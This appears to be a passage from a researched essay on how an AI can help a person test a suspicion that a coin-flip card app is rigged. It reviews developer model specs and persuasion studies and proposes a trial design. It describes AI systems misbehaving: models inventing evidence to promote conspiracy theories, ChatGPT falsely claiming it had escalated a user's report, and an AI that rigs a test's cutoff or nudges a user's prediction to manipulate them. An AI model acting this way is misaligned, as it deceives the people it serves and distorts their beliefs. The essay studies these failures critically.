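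An AI could therefore agree on sensible rules with a user and, a hundred messages later, count a prediction that nearly came true as a success. With the card player, the written record limits the damage, because anyone can count the wins again. That check isn't available when the result depends on whether a stranger's glance was hostile.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI (2025) addressed almost exactly this question in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In one example, a calm user says that newscasters can read their thoughts. In the approved reply, the model asks whether the user has ever had a thought that the newscasters didn't mention. The model is asking for counterevidence from past experience and doesn't ask for a prediction.

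In the next example, the user is stressed and asks why the newscasters are targeting them, and OpenAI faults the same reply for ignoring the distress. In the better answer, the AI says that it can't tell them why newscasters would single them out, that stress can produce such experiences, and that talking to a clinician or someone they trust could help. It also gives a crisis line in case they feel unsafe. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI tells models not to provide diagnoses.

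The approved reply to the calm user opens with "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link", which a deluded person could take as agreement. A rater quoted in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noticed the same problem in GPT-5, which consistently challenged false claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them.

OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, a change it announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

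The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *System prompts* are blunter. They instruct Claude to avoid reinforcing beliefs that may be symptoms of psychosis or mania, and to share its concerns "explicitly and openly", without sugar-coating them or treating the person like a child. Claude can suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person. It should also watch for growing detachment from reality in conversations that start harmlessly, as one about a card app might.

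### What the AI can do instead

The AI should respond to the fear before the claim. One of OpenAI's model replies is to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In it, the AI acknowledges that the user is scared, then says plainly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so there may be no single correct wording.

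How firmly the AI can disagree depends on the claim. It doesn't need a test to know that aircraft can't steal thoughts, but it can't know whether a neighbour has been following someone. Flatly denying that could be wrong and leave a person in real danger without help. The AI can instead say what it doubts and what it can't judge.

The AI might tell the woman who has stopped going out: "That sounds frightening, and I'm sorry you've been stuck indoors. I don't believe your neighbours control the app or the traffic lights. I can't tell from here how they've treated you. Is there someone you trust who could come over today?" A visitor could help whether or not the neighbours have done anything. If she asks for a test, the AI can say it doesn't think one would make her safer, and return to how she is sleeping and who could be with her. If she might hurt herself or someone else, or is in immediate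 danger, it should direct her to emergency services or a crisis line.

The AI must also be honest about what it can do. When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation for review inside OpenAI, which Adler describes as a false promise. A frightened person who believes the AI has already alerted someone may not call anyone else.

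## Can the same technique mislead people?

An AI that can talk the card player out of a false suspicion might also talk them out of a true one, or into a new one. Costello and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, on how well LLMs can mislead people.

To take part, people had to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then discussed the theory with an LLM that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. About 91% of the theories failed an automated fact-check. The table shows the results when the LLM was told to argue for the theory.

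| Model told to argue for the theory | Average change in belief (points out of 100) | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence except where they required accuracy. In the first two experiments, GPT-4o lowered belief by 12 to 13 points when arguing against the theory, about as much as it raised belief when arguing in favor. But the model without safeguards moved more people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory (16%) than when it argued for one (7%).

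Requiring accuracy removed about two thirds of GPT-4o's power to promote a theory and hardly affected its power to debunk one. Some of the loss came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't make the case (about 15%), often because listing accurate facts led it to argue against the theory. But it could still mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. For example, an AI could tell the card player that other games have secretly changed their odds and that this company profits when players lose. Both statements might be true, but neither is evidence about the flips.

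When instructed to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. The other three models in that experiment followed their instructions in 88% to 97% of conversations.

Users couldn't easily tell which AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, people said they had learned more from the AI that argued for the theory than from the one that argued against it (6.15 versus 5.14 out of 10), and they found it more collaborative and no more biased. This may be because the AI arguing against the theory had to challenge something they half believed. A pooled analysis of all four experiments suggests the opposite, so the preference may not extend to newer models.

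Corrections worked well. The researchers told misled participants that the AI might have lied, then had a second AI rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the misleading conversation. But the correction came immediately, from people who knew exactly what the AI had said, and a card player who has talked to a dishonest chatbot at home is unlikely to get such a correction.

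### Persuasion and accuracy

A developer can end up with a dishonest chatbot without wanting one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 LLMs try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The most persuasive approach was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to do this, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

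Training for persuasion also made claims less accurate. The researchers built a second model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates. With open-source LLMs, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive setups overall, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

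The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one LLM to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Similarly, in Costello's last experiment, Gemini lied about twice as often as Claude but raised belief less. Perhaps a model that has to produce more claims runs out of good ones.

A developer who rewarded a chatbot for getting users to drop their suspicions could make it more convincing and less accurate. If the chatbot also proposed prediction tests, the reward would favour tests that even true suspicions tend to fail.

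A friendly manner can add to the problem. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new health assistant. It gave them false information, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. A small warning icon did not reduce their trust. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button to check the answer. Nearly half of those who could check did so. People who choose to check may be more sceptical anyway, but the result suggests that telling the card player "I could be wrong" helps less than giving them something to verify.

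### An honest invitation and a rigged one

A prediction test gives the player something to verify, because the AI can't invent the number of wins. But the AI usually proposes the rules, and it can choose them dishonestly. Here is an honest invitation:

"You think you win about 30% of ties, and I think it's about half. Let's count the next 50. I suggest we count 18 or fewer wins as support for your view. The chance of a result that low is 86% if you're right and about 3% if I am."

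And here is a rigged one:

"You think you win about 30% of ties, and I think it's about half. Let's count the next 50. We don't want to accuse anyone unfairly, so I suggest we count 10 or fewer wins as support for your view. That way, there's less than one chance in 80,000 of blaming a fair app."

The second invitation contains no false statement, but the AI leaves out that an app with a 30% win rate would pass this test 92% of the time. Even 15 wins, the number the player predicted, would count as evidence against rigging. A player who knew only that they had won more than 10 ties should lower their belief in rigging from 80% to just 79%.

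An AI can rig a test in either direction, as this comparison of four rules shows.

| Rule for blaming the app | Chance of blaming a fair app | Chance of blaming an app with a 30% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or fewer wins in 50 | 3.25% | 86% |
| 10 or fewer wins in 50 | 0.001% | 8% |
| 2 or fewer wins in 10 | 5.5% | 38% |
| Five losses in a row at some point in 50 | 55% | 97% |

The company's support chatbot might suggest 10 wins in 50, or a test of only ten ties. A sycophantic chatbot might suggest the losing streak, the test most likely to give the player the answer they want.

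An AI can also rig the prediction. Suppose the player suspects a 40% win rate, and the AI says, "From how you describe it, it sounds more like 20%." The player agrees, predicts 10 wins in 50, and gets 20. That result favours a fair app over a 20% win rate by about 68 to 1, so the prediction seems to have failed badly. But it also favours the player's original 40% over a fair app by 2.7 to 1, so the AI has talked the player out of a suspicion that the evidence supports.

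The player can expose all of these tricks by asking how often the test would come out in their favour if they were right, and how often if they were wrong. An honest AI gives both figures without being asked. The player can check them with a binomial calculator or by asking a different company's AI.

### When is the invitation manipulative?

The rigged invitations are clearly dishonest, but some cases are less obvious, and philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. (Manipulation here means influencing a person by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning, not rigging the flips.)

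In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The 10-win cutoff fits this definition well because few people have a good sense of how often a rigged app would pass a test, and the trick stops working once the AI explains it.

Suppose the AI offers the honest test but doesn't mention that it expects the player's prediction to fail. Its expectation can't affect the flips, and 24 wins would be equally strong evidence if the player had known about it. The player can see the evidence that changes their mind, so by this definition the AI's silence alone isn't manipulation, though a player who finds out later may feel set up.

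Critics object that people can manipulate openly. Guilt trips often work even when the victim sees what is going on. An AI that said, "After all this counting, it would be a shame if you still didn't believe me," would hide nothing but would still be pressing the player to accept a result for a bad reason.

In a second group of accounts, manipulation bypasses or corrupts reasoning. "Bypasses" is too narrow, because a liar relies on the victim to reason from a false premise. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator thinks they should meet. This covers guilt trips as well as lies. It also explains why a prediction test can use surprise without being manipulative. If a player expected 15 wins and got 24, surprise fits the evidence. It no longer fits if the AI talked the player into lowering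 the prediction from 40% to 20% to make the miss more dramatic.

Noggle's account depends on what the influencer thinks, which makes it hard to apply to an LLM. If the AI proposed 10 wins because of an arithmetic mistake, it would be wrong but not manipulative, and the player couldn't tell the difference. Moti Gorin has objected that people can manipulate others with good reasons. For example, a company's chatbot might offer the honest 50-tie test only because a reassured player keeps paying. Michael Klenk suggests that manipulators are careless, in that they use whatever works without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons. That describes Hackenburg's reply-picking system well, since it ranked replies by their expected effect on opinion, regardless of whether they were true.

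The soundness of the test matters more to the card player than the motive behind it, because the player can check a test's error rates even if a self-interested company proposed it, but has no way to check what a chatbot or its developer intended.

### Neutral and leading questions

Pretending to be neutral is deceptive. An AI that thinks there is a 2% chance of rigging shouldn't say, "I have no idea which of us is right." It can truthfully say, "I can't see the code, so I can't rule it out," but a player could take this to mean the chances are about even. Adding "I'd be surprised, though" prevents that misunderstanding.

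A leading question can mislead people by suggesting the answer or taking a disputed point for granted. For example, "You don't think they'd risk their reputation over a coin flip, do you?" suggests that the app is fair, while "When did the app start cheating you?" assumes that it isn't.

Leading questions can also change what people remember, which matters when the player's win rate comes from memory. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident and asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, the students who had heard "smashed into" were more than twice as likely as those who had heard "hit" to remember broken glass, though the film showed none.

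The AI can check whether a question is neutral by imagining asking it of someone who is certain that the app is fair. "How did you arrive at that figure?" suits that person as well as someone who suspects manipulation. But an AI that asks neutral questions only of people it disagrees with is still steering them, because being questioned may make people less sure of ordinary beliefs too, as Meyer and colleagues' food question suggests. The AI can partly make up for this by saying why it is asking.

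### Stating a view or holding it back

The case for stating the AI's view is that the player can then allow for it. A player who knows that the AI expects a fair result has a reason to look harder at the cutoff it proposes. Openness also does little harm, since debunking dialogues still worked when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds. A commenter on the blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* recommends that a model say when it is being persuasive, avoid persuading where possible, and always be upfront about what it thinks. They think that writing something persuasive and then adding "but believe what you want!" doesn't solve the problem.

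The argument for withholding the AI's view is that the player might defer to it. They might skip the test because the AI sounded sure, or predict 22 wins instead of 15 to avoid looking foolish. Liao and Sundar's participants gave a chatty AI credit it hadn't earned. Here, the AI's 2% estimate is only a judgement from the circumstances. A widely used AI would also push a great many players in the same direction, so any mistake in its starting estimate would spread.

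These arguments are mostly about timing. The AI can say, "I have a guess about this, but I'd like to hear your number first so mine doesn't influence it." The player then knows the AI has a view. The AI shares it once the player has written down a prediction, or earlier if they ask.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI has moved away from a 2024 default for its models, "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists. A strict reading would have ruled out even the honest invitation. By February 2025, OpenAI was telling its models not to lie, "either by making untrue statements or by omitting important context", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. The AI that proposes the 10-win cutoff without mentioning the 92% breaks this rule.

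OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) rules out using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that these red lines are unchanged in the October 2026 version. In the new text, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can raise overlooked considerations and help users reflect, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An AI that expects the player to drop the suspicion after some thought should therefore let the player think it through.

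According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also wants its models to be truthful about their uncertainty and objective by default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. This rules out using the losing-streak test to please an angry player.

Anthropic sets a similar standard in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It wants Claude to avoid deceptive actions and tells it not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Anthropic treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is close to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's idea. It also argues that honesty is even more crucial for Claude than for a person because of Claude's influence on society, in a passage Mowshowitz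 quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new rules. In Costello's last experiment, which used the developers' default safety settings, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

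## How would honest success be measured?

An AI scored on making users less suspicious would do best by talking every player out of every suspicion, including the MapleStory players whose odds Nexon really had changed. The debunking experiments could count a fall in belief as an improvement because they mostly dealt with theories that were probably false. When the card player talks to an AI, neither of them knows whether the suspicion is true, so a fall in belief may be a mistake.

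An AI's persuasiveness doesn't show whether it is right either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an LLM that argued for a particular answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, an LLM that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, while one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate LLM 67% of the time and the inaccurate one only 21%.

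### Telling rigged apps from fair ones

Discernment includes moving people towards true beliefs, so researchers can measure it only if some of the suspicions they study are true. Suppose six card players each rate the chance that their app is rigged. The three whose apps are rigged say 90%, 70% and 50%, and the three whose apps are fair say 80%, 40% and 30%. Pairing each player in the first group with each player in the second gives nine pairs, and in seven of them (78%) the player with the rigged app gives the higher rating. Statisticians call this figure the area under the curve, or AUC. Guessing gives 50% on average, and perfect discernment gives 100%.

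If an AI then lowers all six ratings by 20 points, the AUC is still 78%. Everyone has become less suspicious, but the ratings are no better at separating rigged apps from fair ones.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used this measure to reassess two popular online games, Bad News and Go Viral!. Players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation, which is supposed to help them recognise it later. Earlier researchers had reported that people trusted fake headlines less after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed data from five papers and found that the games mainly made people trust all headlines less, including true ones. Among 96 players in one experiment, the AUC rose only from 73% to 75%, which could be chance, while their general tendency to answer "false" rose by 0.47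 standard deviations. In the largest sample, of 13,564 players, discernment improved by 0.17 standard deviations, but the tendency to answer "false" rose more, by 0.40.

Other researchers dispute this conclusion. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that such games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical in general. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford writes that this analysis moved him back towards thinking the method works, but notes that all the data come from the group that developed the method, so a flaw common to the group's experiments would affect the whole result.

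The choice of test questions can also create an apparent improvement. In an earlier study in India, discernment rose by 0.45 standard deviations after people played Bad News. But everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham swapped the two sets for about half of their 150 participants and found no significant improvement.

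In *True discernment or blind scepticism?*, O'Mahony, Murphy and Linehan (2024) compared four methods in two studies with 1,766 people. The methods based on the same idea as the games made people less likely to believe implausible new conspiracy theories, but no better at judging plausible ones. Only a method that discouraged blind scepticism improved people's judgement of both. Feedback may also help. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) improved discernment by adding practice with feedback to the games. A prediction test shares features with both approaches, because the AI tells the player that the suspicion might be right and the flips then provide feedback.

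### Are people as sure as they should be?

A player who gives every rigged app a 99% chance of being rigged and every fair app a 98% chance has a perfect AUC but is far too suspicious of the fair apps. Researchers therefore also need to measure calibration, which is how well people's stated probabilities match how often they turn out to be right. If people are well calibrated, about 70% of the apps they call 70% likely to be rigged are rigged.

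The Brier score measures calibration and discernment together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the app is rigged and 0 if it is fair. A lower score is better.

| Stated chance of rigging | Truth | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Rigged | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 60% | Fair | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 30% | Fair | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

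The average squared error here is 0.16. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, and if half the apps were rigged, they would be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell rigged apps from fair ones. Squaring penalizes misplaced certainty heavily. A player who is 95% sure that a fair app is rigged scores 0.90 for that judgement.

### False beliefs about money

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) came closer to measuring discernment than most studies of AI persuasion. In its first experiment, people talked to GPT-4o about the financial misconception they held most strongly, such as that better-run companies are always better stocks to buy, and about a neutral statement they agreed with, such as that cats are better pets than dogs. If conversation weakened beliefs regardless of their content, both should have fallen equally. Among the 239 people in the final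 sample, belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement, on a scale from −100 to 100. After adjusting for how strongly people held each belief at the start, the researchers estimated a difference of about 18 points.

However, a neutral statement can't test discernment because it has no right answer. The researchers told the AI to argue against the misconception and gave it finance professors' reasons against it. With similar instructions and plausible reasons, the AI might have lowered belief in a true statement just as much. To find out, they would have needed a second group who discussed true beliefs with an AI that hadn't been told whether they were true.

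The second experiment randomly assigned people to four tasks. Talking to an AI that tried to correct the misconception lowered belief in it by about 49 points compared with an unrelated task. Neither discussing it with an AI told to stay neutral nor writing down reasons for the belief made a detectable difference on average. But 27.6% of those who had the neutral discussion moved at least five points further towards the misconception, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task, so an average can hide harm to a minority. Purely neutral questions may carry the same risk, although belief fell slightly after people used Meyer and colleagues' chatbot.

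The 49-point figure may be too high. Ross and colleagues excluded people who sent the correcting AI fewer than three relevant messages but had no such rule for the other tasks, so they kept only 76% of that group and at least 95% of the others. People who stay in a conversation may be easier to persuade than those who give up on it.

### A trial with a rigged device

A trial of the prediction test needs a device that the researchers control. They would know whether anything was interfering with it, and the participants would have to work that out, as in Cohen and colleagues' gold-mining game.

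Participants play a coin-flip game. Everyone first sees the same 20 results, which the researchers have arranged to include eight wins and a run of five losses. A fair device and one with a 30% win rate would produce eight wins in 20 about equally often, so these results may make people suspicious but give them no real evidence. After that, half the participants play with a fair device and half with one that has a 30% win rate. Participants rate the chance that the device is set against them and tell an AI about their suspicion.

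The AI doesn't know which device each participant has. It is randomly assigned either to contradict the participant, with a good explanation of why fair flips look streaky, or to propose a prediction test. Everyone then plays 50 more flips and rates the device again. If only the prediction group played on, only that group would get new evidence. The contradicted group couldn't show any discernment, because neither they nor the AI would have any information about which device they had.

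The next table uses invented scores to show how the measures work. It assumes that everyone starts at 60% and that everyone in a group changes by the same amount.

| | Belief with a fair device | Belief with a biased device | Discernment | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's reply | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.26 |
| After contradiction | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.26 |
| After a prediction test | 45% | 70% | 25 | 0.15 |

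Contradiction lowers belief by 20 points whether the device is fair or biased, so its discernment is 0. The prediction test lowers belief by 15 points when the device is fair and raises it by 10 when the device is biased, so its discernment is 25. Researchers who tested only fair devices would conclude that contradiction worked better.

The Brier scores hold only if half of the devices are biased. If only 2% were, contradiction would have the better score, 0.16 against 0.20 for the prediction test, because it lowers belief in rigging further when the device is fair, and 98% of devices would be fair. With these invented figures, the prediction test scores better only if more than about 14% of devices are biased. The researchers should report the results for fair and biased devices separately, so that readers can weight them by how common they think rigging is.

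Both invented results also fall far short of ideal reasoning. Someone who starts out 60% sure that the device is rigged, expects a rigged device to give a 30% win rate and then wins 25 of 50 flips should drop to about 2%. If they win only 15, they should rise to about 99%. The researchers can calculate the ideal final rating for each participant and compare it with the actual one. This is fairer than scoring people only on whether they are right about the device, because about 11 of every 350 people with a fair device would win 18 flips or fewer, and they would be right to become more suspicious.

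*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* is a partial precedent. It tested the training against causal illusions on 1,668 Spanish students. As in the smaller experiment, the students judged a useless drug and an effective one that raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%. Trained students rated the useless drug 0.48 standard deviations lower than untrained students did, and the two groups' ratings of the effective drug did not differ significantly.

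### How many people it needs

The main question is whether the gap between fair and biased devices is larger after a prediction test than after contradiction. This is a difference between two differences, which is harder to measure than a single difference because it combines the random error in four group averages. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that its standard error is twice as large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the trial needs:

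people per group = 4 × (2.8 / 0.3)² ≈ 350

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance. The four groups together would need 1,400 people. Detecting a simple difference of the same size between the two replies would take about 350 people in total.

If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.3 standard deviations is 9 points. Detecting an effect as large as the invented 25 points would take only about 45 people per group. Planning for an effect that large would be risky, because differences of this kind are often modest (*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*). If the true effect were half the planned size, the study would need four times as many people.

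With another 700 people, the study could add two groups, one with each device, who keep count without predicting anything. This would be worth the money. If these groups did as well as the prediction group, the benefit would come from the record rather than the prediction. The experiment on water displacement gives some reason to expect that result.

The researchers should also choose their main measure in advance. Higham and his co-authors warn that comparing average ratings can make discernment appear to improve when it hasn't. For example, if most people start near 100%, the scale leaves little room for differences between them, and a general fall in suspicion can reveal existing differences. Reporting the AUC as well would guard against this.

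### What else to measure

The researchers should ask participants again after several weeks. Six months after their training, the Spanish students took another test, in which they judged injections for aliens instead of drugs for patients. About half of the original effect remained, even though the story was new. But some participants drop out before a follow-up. Ross and colleagues found that corrections persisted after ten days, but only 41% of the people they tried to recontact took part. At that rate, the card trial would have about 144 people left per group and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.47 standard deviations or more.

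To test whether people have learned something general, the researchers could give them a new suspicion to investigate without the AI, such as a music player that seems to avoid their favourite songs. Help from an AI doesn't necessarily teach people to manage alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people who judged news items over a month. Talking to an AI improved their accuracy by 21% on the items they discussed, but their unaided accuracy on new items after the conversations was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. Their unaided accuracy before each session's conversation did not change significantly, so it isn't clear that they lost any skill, but there was no sign that they gained any.

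Users should also be able to restate the reasoning, including which results would have supported rigging. A player who has merely given in may say only, "That makes sense." *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with LLMs, codes that reply as polite interest and "I'm convinced now" as a change of belief. Even the second reply doesn't show that the person could explain the evidence to another player.

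After the conversation, the researchers should tell users what the AI was trying to do, how likely it thought rigging was, and how often its test would have given the wrong answer. They should then ask whether users would still have agreed to the conversation. If many object, the AI was probably relying on influence that works only while it is hidden. The researchers should ask this before users learn which device they had, because people may approve of any method that happened to give them the right answer. Approval is only a supplementary measure, since users can approve of a method that misled them.

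The researchers should measure harm separately by recording how many people's beliefs moved at least five points against their evidence, how many people were upset, and how many wanted to keep playing to win back their losses. They should also report how many people quit each version and include those people in the analysis, for instance by assuming that their beliefs didn't change. Otherwise, a method that drove away its most stubborn users would look better than it was.

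### Telling participants the truth

The trial deceives people. Everyone sees an arranged opening, half of them play on a biased device, and the AI wrongly tells some of that half that the flips are fair. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that their study involved some deception and that they would get a full explanation at the end. The card trial should do the same, and should exclude people with gambling problems or signs of persecutory delusions.

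Telling participants afterwards that someone really was secretly controlling their flips could do harm by making them more suspicious of every app they use. The researchers should therefore show each participant the device's settings and full record, and explain that they built the device for the experiment and that it is not evidence about commercial games.

Researchers have to decide when to tell participants the truth. If they reveal it on the first day, a later question about the same device will measure only whether people remember the answer. If they wait several weeks, some people will believe something false until then. A reasonable compromise is to explain the first device immediately and use a new one for the follow-up. That would still measure whether the method of reasoning lasts, but not how long the original change in belief would have lasted.

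### Can simulated users replace people?

Having LLMs play the suspicious users would be much cheaper, but they may not change their minds as people do. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) reports that when models should simply confirm that a user holds a false belief, they tend to check the claim and override what the user said. A model playing the card player might therefore abandon the suspicion because it already knows about coin flips, and researchers would mistakenly attribute the change to the AI's reply.

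Models can also be persuaded too easily. In one conversation in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), a model correctly said that elves in The Lord of the Rings are immortal, then changed its answer by the third turn. When Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times about each of their statements on finance, it sometimes agreed with a misconception and sometimes disagreed. Newer models may be more consistent, but they still lack a person's experience of losing money and feeling cheated.

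Simulated users can help researchers find and fix faults in the AI before the trial begins. Researchers could run thousands of conversations to check that the AI states the error rates correctly, sticks to the agreed cutoff when a user argues, and accepts a result that favours rigging. They would still need the 1,400 people to find out how much either reply changes a suspicious person's mind.
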